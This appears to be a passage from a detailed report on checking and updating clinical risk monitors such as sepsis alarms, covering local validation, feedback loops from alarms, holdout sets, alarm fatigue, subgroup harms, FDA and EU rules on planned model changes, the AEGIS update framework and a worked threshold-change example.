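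Swaminathan and colleagues also object that nobody has defined "local". They expect patients in London to differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. If a sedation protocol or a way of recording family history causes an error, hospitals that use the same one should share a correction, wherever they are.

The case for local testing also starts from the observation that practice affects predictions. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that identifies patients at risk of a contagious diarrheal infection. It works well at the large hospital that built it but fails at a rural partner hospital, because it learned the risks under the large hospital's program to control antibiotic use and the rural hospital has no such program. This failure is no reason for the large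 hospital to stop using the model, but the hospital should update it if the program ends.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose recurring local validation, in which each site would test a model on its own past records, run it silently on live cases, and repeat the test at intervals after switching it on. They argue that it would be suspicious if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those places. Local tests can also measure how staff respond to the alarms, which a test on another hospital's data cannot. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, likewise expect performance to vary because populations and measurements differ between places and change over time.

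Two studies give some support to checking corrections locally. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls* (2022) reports that recalibration fixed a model in the patients used to develop it. But a second group of patients had 1.84 times as many falls over ten years as the recalibrated model predicted. The 95% prediction interval for this ratio was 1.28 to 2.64, so practices would probably need corrections of different sizes. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* (2023), a model's calibration intercept fell from 0.81 to 0.04 after recalibration and was 0.13 in a separate test set, so most of the correction held, though it looked slightly better on the data used to produce it.

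These positions conflict less than they seem to, because recalibration is only one possible response to an error that validation finds. Nigam Shah is an author of both the article against reflexive recalibration and the one proposing recurring local validation. After finding an error, Youssef and colleagues would fine-tune the model on data from the silent period and consider even small amounts useful, whereas Swaminathan and colleagues would first look for the cause of the error. In Ebrahim's simulations, 100 patients were too few to correct a nearly accurate model, which supports some caution.

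The number of hospitals is a good reason not to run 5,000 formal studies, but a weaker reason not to run automatic checks, which a shared record system could do everywhere. Small hospitals would still have too few events to rely on their own results. They could pool results with hospitals that use the same equipment and definitions, then look for a local cause only where the error is large.

A site also has to judge whether the cause of a shift will last. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on data from the next six years. Its performance fell mostly between 2020 and 2022, the main years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Retraining every six months slightly raised the average AUROC, a measure of ranking, from 0.875 to 0.893, but retraining every three months brought no further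 gain (0.892).

Sometimes a site has to act before it knows why a monitor's risk estimates are wrong. If the monitor underestimates risk and misses are more harmful than false alarms, temporarily lowering the alarm threshold protects people while staff investigate. A correction that removes alarms is more dangerous, because the site will miss events if the cause is an undiscovered fault. The site should therefore require stronger evidence about the cause before removing alarms than before adding them.

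### Alarms that prevent the events they predict

*From bedside to bench* (2026) points out that repeating a validation after deployment has its own problems. The main one is that a successful alarm changes the outcome it predicted.

Suppose a monitor correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. The alarm threshold is 30%, so staff treat all of them, and 20 of every 100 deteriorate instead of 40. An analyst who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the monitor overestimates risk and will recalibrate it to report 20%. That is below the threshold, so the alarms and the extra treatment stop, and the risk returns to 40%. The new probability matched the recorded outcomes exactly, but using it causes 20 additional events per 100 patients.

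The next recalibration will raise the probability to 40% again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyze such cycles with the equation

next score = h(current score),

where h gives the risk that results when staff respond to the current score. They assume that higher scores bring more treatment, so h falls as the score rises. There is then exactly one score that correctly predicts its own effect. If h is steeper than −1 at that point, repeated updates generally swing between two values forever. If the response is mild enough, the updates settle.

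Suppose that instead of using a threshold, staff treat a share of these patients equal to the score, and treatment halves a patient's risk. The overall risk is then 40% × (1 − score/2), and repeated recalibration moves the score from 40% to 32%, then 33.6%, and eventually 33.3%. That final score correctly predicts the share of patients who will deteriorate when staff respond to it. But to decide whom to treat, staff need the risk under usual care without the alarm, which is still 40%. A stable calibration result therefore doesn't prove that the monitor gives the probability staff need.

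Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect using a published hospital model. They assumed that alarms led staff to treat some patients who had not been treated, and that some of these treatments prevented the event. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell significantly, although its real predictive ability had not changed. In further simulations, when alarms raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured positive predictive value was about 65% below.

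Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, simulated the consequences for patients when risks drift over time. These consequences worsened if nobody updated the model, because it gradually became less accurate. They also worsened dramatically under naive updating, which refits the model to outcomes without allowing for the treatments that its scores prompted.

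The feedback can also run in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds the treatment and the patient dies. After more such deaths, an updated model puts the chance at 0%. Recalibration then fits the model to deaths that its own predictions helped cause, and improvements in the treatment go unnoticed because these patients never receive it.

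### Getting labels that the alarms have not changed

The simplest source of such labels is a silent period before the monitor goes live, as in the Boston sepsis study. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends this step partly because it tests the data and workflow without affecting care. Patients in a silent period get no benefit from the alarms, but the site doesn't yet know whether the monitor works there. The labels eventually go out of date, though, and switching off an established alarm to collect new ones is harder to justify.

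A site can instead estimate what would have happened without the alarms. For positive predictive value, Ansari and colleagues derive the correction

corrected value = observed value − (effect of the alarms on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients with an alarm).

In the earlier example, suppose the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 in the hospital, so 10% of patients have an alarm. Treatment prevents 20 events, so the alarms lower the overall event rate by 2 percentage points. The observed positive predictive value is 20%. The corrected value is 20% + (2% ÷ 10%), or 40%, which is the flagged patients' risk without the alarm.

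The effect of the alarms is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues multiply the effect of treatment among treated patients by the share of patients treated, before and after deployment, and take the difference. If treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points and the share treated rises from 5% to 15%, the alarms lower average risk by 2 percentage points. In their simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely followed the true values. But the method requires data on every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and a hospital cannot test whether it has them all. The method also assumes that the monitor affects care only through its alarms and makes one prediction per patient.

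Adding treatment to the monitor's inputs can make the problem worse. Staff tend to treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary prediction model may associate treatment with danger and give treated patients even higher risks. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, preferably using data from randomized trials. Such models need more data than a hospital usually has, and stronger assumptions if the data come from routine care.

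Ansari and colleagues assume that the monitor acts only through alarms. If so, an apparent overestimate caused solely by treatment prompted by alarms should appear only above the alarm threshold, and predicted and observed risks should still agree below it. An overestimate on both sides points to some other cause, such as a lower base rate.

Randomization needs fewer assumptions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. The site uses their outcomes to estimate risk under usual care and update the model. Patients who triggered an alarm but received no treatment are not a substitute, because staff may have left them untreated because they seemed less ill.

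The paper calculates the best holdout size for a score that identifies pregnant women who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a holdout of 10,271 women, or 2.6%. The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 35 additional cases of pre-eclampsia in this group, depending on which of two estimates of the risk without the score is used. These numbers are only illustrative because the calculation relied on artificial data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.

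A single hospital would have to withhold scores from a much larger share of its patients. If prediction error is inversely proportional to the number of patients held out, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. By this rule, a site with 4,000 pregnancies would need to hold out about 1,000, or a quarter of them. Running one holdout across a network of similar hospitals would be fairer. Recalibration would also need a smaller group than a full refit.

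Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be unethical, because an inaccurate score then affects everyone instead of a small group. Ansari and colleagues object that once an alarm has become part of normal care, withholding it may put patients at risk. That risk depends on how much harm the alarm prevents. In the example with a 40% risk, observing 100 events would require withholding alarms from 250 patients, and treatment could have prevented 50 of those events. Withholding the alarms would be very hard to defend if clinicians already know that the treatment works.

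Randomizing only patients with scores close to the threshold would cause less expected harm, since an alarm's expected benefit and burden are roughly equal there. However, it would measure calibration only in that range, and estimating the harm from randomizing relies on the probabilities that the site is checking. Balcarcel and colleagues also discuss trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a monitor or go without it. These trials can show whether the monitor improves outcomes, but they may take years, and the model may need another update by then.

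### Cases that nobody checks

Many sites learn the true outcome only for cases that raise an alarm. A moderation team may read only flagged messages, and a factory may open only the parts that its inspection system rejects. In 10,000 cases at a 1% base rate, the monitor from the first section flags 80 of the 100 events, raises 495 false alarms and leaves 9,425 cases unflagged, including 20 events.

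If the site records every unchecked case as harmless, its labels will show 100% sensitivity and no risk below the threshold. If it then raises the threshold to reduce alarms, it will also stop checking events between the old and new thresholds, so its records will still show no misses. Repeated recalibration can therefore silence more and more correct alarms without any measured drop in sensitivity.

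Leaving out the unchecked cases causes the opposite error. Of the 575 cases the site checked, 80 were events, so the base rate appears to be 14%. Recalibrating the monitor to that rate would make it greatly overestimate the risk of ordinary cases.

The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases and weight each one by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose half of the 20 missed events are among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged cases. A team that checks a random fifth of those 500 will find about two events, and each counts as five, which gives the correct estimate of ten. An estimate based on two events is very uncertain. The team also has to sample the remaining 8,925 cases, which contain the other ten events. Ansari and colleagues' corrections for sensitivity and specificity also require this information, because they use the event rate among patients without an alarm.

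Hospitals can have a milder form of this problem because live sepsis alerts can prompt the orders used to identify cases. This makes flagged patients appear riskier, while successful treatment makes them appear less risky. These errors can cancel out, so even good calibration on routine records may be misleading.

### Fewer alarms may not mean less harm

A monitor with accurate probabilities can still overwhelm the people who respond to its alarms. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists alarm fatigue as one reason a well-validated model can fail in practice. Raising the threshold to reduce alarms usually increases the share that are correct, but it also adds missed events, so a higher positive predictive value doesn't prove that patients are safer.

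Suppose 25 of 1,000 patients will have an event, and a missed event does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table compares two thresholds on these assumptions, with an alarm that staff ignore counted as no alarm.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 50 |
| Right alarms | 20 | 15 |
| Share of alarms right | 20% | 30% |
| Harm if staff answer every alarm | 175 | 225 |
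| Harm if staff answer 60% of alarms at the lower threshold and 90% at the higher one | 295 | 250 |

If staff answer every alarm, the higher threshold does more harm. It avoids 45 false alarms but misses five more events, which together count as much as 95 false alarms. If staff ignore many alarms at the lower threshold, the higher one does less harm, because staff respond to an average of 13.5 events with it and only 12 with the lower one. The case for raising the threshold therefore depends on how much response rates improve, which a site can measure by trying the higher threshold on a few wards.

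Automation bias is a reason to be cautious about recalibrating. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes it as clinicians deferring to an algorithm even when their own judgment would have been correct. Staff who rely on a monitor may be reassured when no alarm sounds, so patients who no longer trigger an alarm after recalibration could get less attention than they would on a ward without a monitor.

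Net benefit gives a more general way to compare thresholds and corrections:

net benefit = (right alarms ÷ all cases) − (false alarms ÷ all cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If staff answer every alarm, the lower threshold has a net benefit of 15.8 per 1,000 patients and the higher one 13.2. Never raising an alarm gives 0, and flagging everybody gives −26.3. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* discusses a definition under which miscalibration is clinically harmful only if it makes a model worse than both of these policies. The higher threshold would pass that test, even though its net benefit is 2.6 per 1,000 patients below that of the lower one. The paper therefore recommends considering recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve a model's usefulness, even if the model already beats both policies.

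A small calibration error may not matter. If recalibration changes a patient's estimated risk from 60% to 55% and the alarm threshold is 10%, the alarm sounds either way. The correction is still useful if staff use the probability to decide whom to see first or what to tell a patient.

### Corrections that harm a smaller group

A correction can reduce the average error and still harm some of the people at a site. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, but the true risk is 5% for 800 of them and 10% for the other 200. The average true risk is 6%, so adjusting the intercept lowers every prediction to 6%. The average error falls from 4 percentage points to 1.6, but the error for the smaller group rises from zero to 4. If the alarm threshold is 8%, the monitor stops raising alarms for this group, including for the 20 patients who will have the event.

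*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) examined a model in use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Adjusting the model's intercept and slope improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups, and generally worked better than adjusting only the intercept. A site should make the same comparison before applying a correction, and count the correct alarms each group would lose.

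Fitting a separate correction for each group requires enough events in every group and again raises the question of why the model is wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the Framingham heart disease model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers adjusted it using each group's own incidence and average risk factors but did not discuss why the errors had occurred. Changing the intercept in this way is equivalent to adding race as an input, which Swaminathan and colleagues say usually meets with disapproval without a strong causal justification. If the real cause is diet, treatment or access to care, a correction based on race will be wrong for members of the group whose circumstances differ.

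Missing diagnoses are another possible cause. If doctors test one group less often, its recorded event rate will be too low, and recalibrating the model separately for that group will lower the group's predicted risks. The model would then raise fewer alarms for patients whose illness doctors already tend to miss.

### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Evidence at the site | Response |
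|---|---|---|
| Different base rate | Event cases and non-event cases each look as they did in training | Correct the probabilities for the new base rate, and keep a shared probability threshold if the costs are the same |
| Faulty sensor | Old and new devices give different readings for the same case | Repair the device or correct its readings before considering recalibration |
| Changed outcome definition | The old and new definitions give different labels for the same records | Decide which events the alarm should find, relabel past cases, and then recalibrate if an error remains |
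| Changed practice | The error begins with a new treatment, test or admission policy | Recalibrate on later cases if the change will last, or refit the model if it affects some patients more than others |
| Alarms that prevent events | The monitor overestimates risk only above the alarm threshold | Keep the original probabilities, and estimate the risk without alarms from silent, randomized or causally adjusted data |
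| Too few events | The estimated correction is so uncertain that no correction is also plausible | Keep the original model or borrow from similar sites while collecting more labels |
| Poor ranking | AUROC is low within the site, using true labels and a suitable comparison | Improve the inputs, or adapt or replace the model |

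## Rules for changing a monitor already in use

A site may not be free to make the correction it has chosen. When a monitor is a medical device, its manufacturer must show that a changed version is safe, and the hospital can change only the settings that the manufacturer allows it to. Regulators in the United States and the European Union both allow manufacturers to plan some changes in advance, but on different terms.

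### Changes approved in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a 2024 version. The guidance is not binding, and a plan is optional.

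A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and compares each new version with the device before any changes.

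Comparing each new version with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were allowed to lower sensitivity by one percentage point from the previous version, five updates could take it from 80% to 75% without breaking the limit.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the current guidance, a plan can include changes that are global or local to a site or patient, and automatic or manual, as long as they stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer could therefore propose to reset each hospital's threshold using local cases, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated minimum. The FDA would probably reject a general promise to recalibrate when necessary, because it wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

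The 2024 version says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. This makes sense for a model sold everywhere, but it doesn't show whether a threshold suits a particular hospital, so a plan for local thresholds also needs a test on each hospital's own cases.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 version, describes an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed retraining to make detection faster if sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. A retrained version that was 20% faster and equally accurate needed no new application. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug did need one, because the plan didn't mention that change. If a planned change doesn't achieve its required results, the manufacturer must reassess it and will usually need to apply again.

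The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users about each update and the device's current performance. Hospitals need this information because an update can shift the scores to which a local threshold is applied, as happened with the language-model probes. The FDA requires manufacturers of one type of sepsis risk assessment device to have a plan for managing its performance after it goes on sale.

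### Planned changes under European law

Two European laws can apply to a hospital monitor. The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate data on devices in use, following a written plan that is part of the technical documentation for most devices (*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, 2026). The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

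Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyze performance data throughout a high-risk system's life. Under Article 26, the deployer, such as a hospital, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 25 makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, so a hospital that retrains a vendor's monitor could take on the vendor's legal duties.

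Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, and a monitor with a fixed model and an adjustable threshold does not. Article 3's definition of a substantial modification should still protect a planned threshold change, because it covers only unplanned changes. However, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, consider the boundary of a substantial modification unclear and say that no European law yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's change control plans. A manufacturer must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, even for changes that the AI Act exempts.

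The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

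### Missing standards and uneven testing

These laws require monitoring but don't specify which test to use or how bad a result must be before someone acts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected such gaps for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They held three workshops with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers.

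They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants wanted ways to set a performance baseline and to decide how large a departure from it should trigger a review. True outcomes were often late, expensive or unavailable, and drift was hard to detect. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, who could act on a problem and what should prompt a new evaluation.

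The NIST report records opinions and focuses on generative AI, so it doesn't prove that hospitals lack usable methods. Earlier sections described several, including exact limits on false alarms. The larger problem is the lack of agreement on which methods to use and what people must do after a bad result. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) concludes that the AI Act's monitoring requirements are ahead of the methods needed to meet them. The postponement gives standards bodies more time, but manufacturers already have to monitor medical devices.

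A small survey suggests that hospitals vary widely in how they test AI. KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a hospital system, interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 93% of their organizations had deployed AI from outside vendors, and 92% of those had evaluated it. Only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a tool worked in practice, while others meant checking accuracy, bias and drift over time.

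The survey included 27 leaders, so each answer changes a percentage by almost four points. It also provides little evidence about how hospitals test safety alarms, because the most common tools were for clinical documentation.

### Four decisions and a separate alarm

AEGIS, a framework from Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, is an attempt to turn monitoring duties into rules that software can apply. Afdideh and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. Whenever new data arrive, AEGIS retrains the model and tests the new version on a fixed set of cases that it never uses for training. It then makes one of four decisions, checking them in this order:

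1. Reject the new version if its performance is below a safety floor.
2. Send it for clinical review if its performance is only just above the floor or too far below a fixed reference.
3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the inputs have shifted moderately.
4. Approve it if it passes every check.

A separate alarm sounds if the version already in use performs badly on the newest data or if the inputs have shifted drastically. A new version can therefore be approved while the alarm is sounding for the old one.

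The researchers first tested AEGIS on a sepsis model. The original version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, a specificity of 93.3% and an AUROC of 0.922. They set the safety floor at 65% sensitivity and allowed a drop of 1.5 percentage points from the original. AEGIS approved five updates using data from the original hospital. The table shows the next five, for which they deliberately changed or damaged the data.

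| New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Decision on new version | Alarm about old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Conditional approval | No |
| Clean data added to a mixed training set | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review | No |
| 100 patients with extreme measurements | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approval | Yes |
| Clean data | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approval | No |
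| 25,000 patients with corrupted data and outcomes | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Rejection | Yes |

These results confirm that the software can reach every decision, but not that its decisions are good. The third version was 2.6 points less sensitive than the original, which exceeds the allowed drop, yet AEGIS approved it. The paper's comparison shows that the same version would have gone to clinical review without the separate alarm. A hospital might reasonably want that review, especially when the version in use is also in doubt.

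The AUROC hardly changed in any row, even where sensitivity fell to 42.8%. The rejected version still ranked patients almost as well as the original, so a lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost sensitivity. AEGIS correctly blocked the version as it stood, but resetting the threshold is not one of its four possible decisions.

The researchers also tested whether AEGIS could detect a real difference between two hospitals. Its drift score appears to be the share of 34 inputs whose distributions differ significantly from those in the reference data. The threshold for a moderate shift was 0.30.

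| Patients per batch | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital exceeded the threshold. But the score rose with batch size even when the difference between the hospitals stayed the same, so a small hospital could have the same shift as a large one and get no warning. Scores for the second hospital's data never reached 0.90, the level for a drastic shift. The score also cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

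The second test used a model that outlines brain tumors. AEGIS approved five of 12 new versions. It rejected the last five because they overlapped less with experts' outlines than the best approved version, which scored 0.742 (1 is perfect). All five were above the safety floor of 0.676. If AEGIS had allowed each version to score slightly more than 0.019 below the latest approved one, it would have approved all five, and the overlap would have fallen to 0.698 in small steps. Comparison with a fixed original is meant to prevent such losses from accumulating.

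Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS to help manufacturers document and control changes, but it has no legal power to approve a device. They used only past data and describe their thresholds as illustrative.

### One threshold change from request to rollback

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient stays a year, 300 of them with sepsis. Its monitor raises an alarm at a score of 25 or higher, and nurses have begun to ignore the alarms. Ward staff ask to raise the threshold to 30.

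The hospital first records the reason for the request, the evidence behind it, and the current model version and threshold. It rules out a faulty device or a changed definition as the cause of the extra alarms, and checks that the manufacturer allows a threshold of 30. If not, the manufacturer has to make the change.

The hospital then decides, before it sees any test results, how much sensitivity it is willing to lose, here at most five percentage points. It tests the old and new thresholds on a year of local cases that it didn't use to choose the new one.

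| | Threshold of 25 | Threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 240 of 300 | 234 of 300 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 78% |
| False alarms | 1,455 | 1,067 |
| Share of alarms right | 14% | 18% |

The new threshold misses six more sepsis cases than the old one, which lowers sensitivity by two percentage points. The hospital can be 95% confident that the true loss is no more than 3.9 points, so the change passes. If the test had included only 50 sepsis cases and the new threshold had missed one more than the old one, the measured loss would also be two points, but the upper limit would be about nine points and the change would fail.

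The hospital should also compare the harm from the extra misses with the harm from the false alarms avoided. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the six extra misses do as much harm as 114 false alarms, while the change avoids 388. This comparison assumes that staff answer every alarm and that past alarms at scores of 25 to 29 did not prevent any sepsis.

The next step is a silent run, in which the old threshold stays live while the software records which alarms the new one would remove. In four weeks, with about 770 stays, the new threshold would remove about 30 alarms, probably including no more than one for a patient with sepsis. The hospital can confirm that the software works and that alarms would fall as expected, but it would need far longer to measure the loss of sensitivity. A silent run also can't show whether nurses would respond better to fewer alarms.

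Someone outside the team that requested a change should approve it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends naming an accountable owner for each clinical AI system and letting at least one person or body outside the deploying team trigger a review. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every model update as a controlled change, with version records, test criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to suspend or reverse the update.

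The approval should state what would lead the hospital to restore the old threshold. After the change, the hospital keeps recording scores and checks the outcomes of patients who score between 25 and 29. It expects about six sepsis cases a year among them. Three cases within four weeks would occur by chance in only about 1% of four-week periods, so that is a reasonable trigger for rollback. Restoring a threshold is simple, but reversing a retraining requires the hospital or manufacturer to have kept the old model, its input processing and its threshold.

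Rollback does not help if the old version is unsafe too, for example because a new laboratory analyzer has distorted the inputs to both. In this situation, AEGIS rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the one in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends having either a rollback or a human-only pathway ready. Here the hospital needs the human-only pathway, with staff watching for sepsis without the monitor until someone repairs the inputs or supplies a version that passes the tests.
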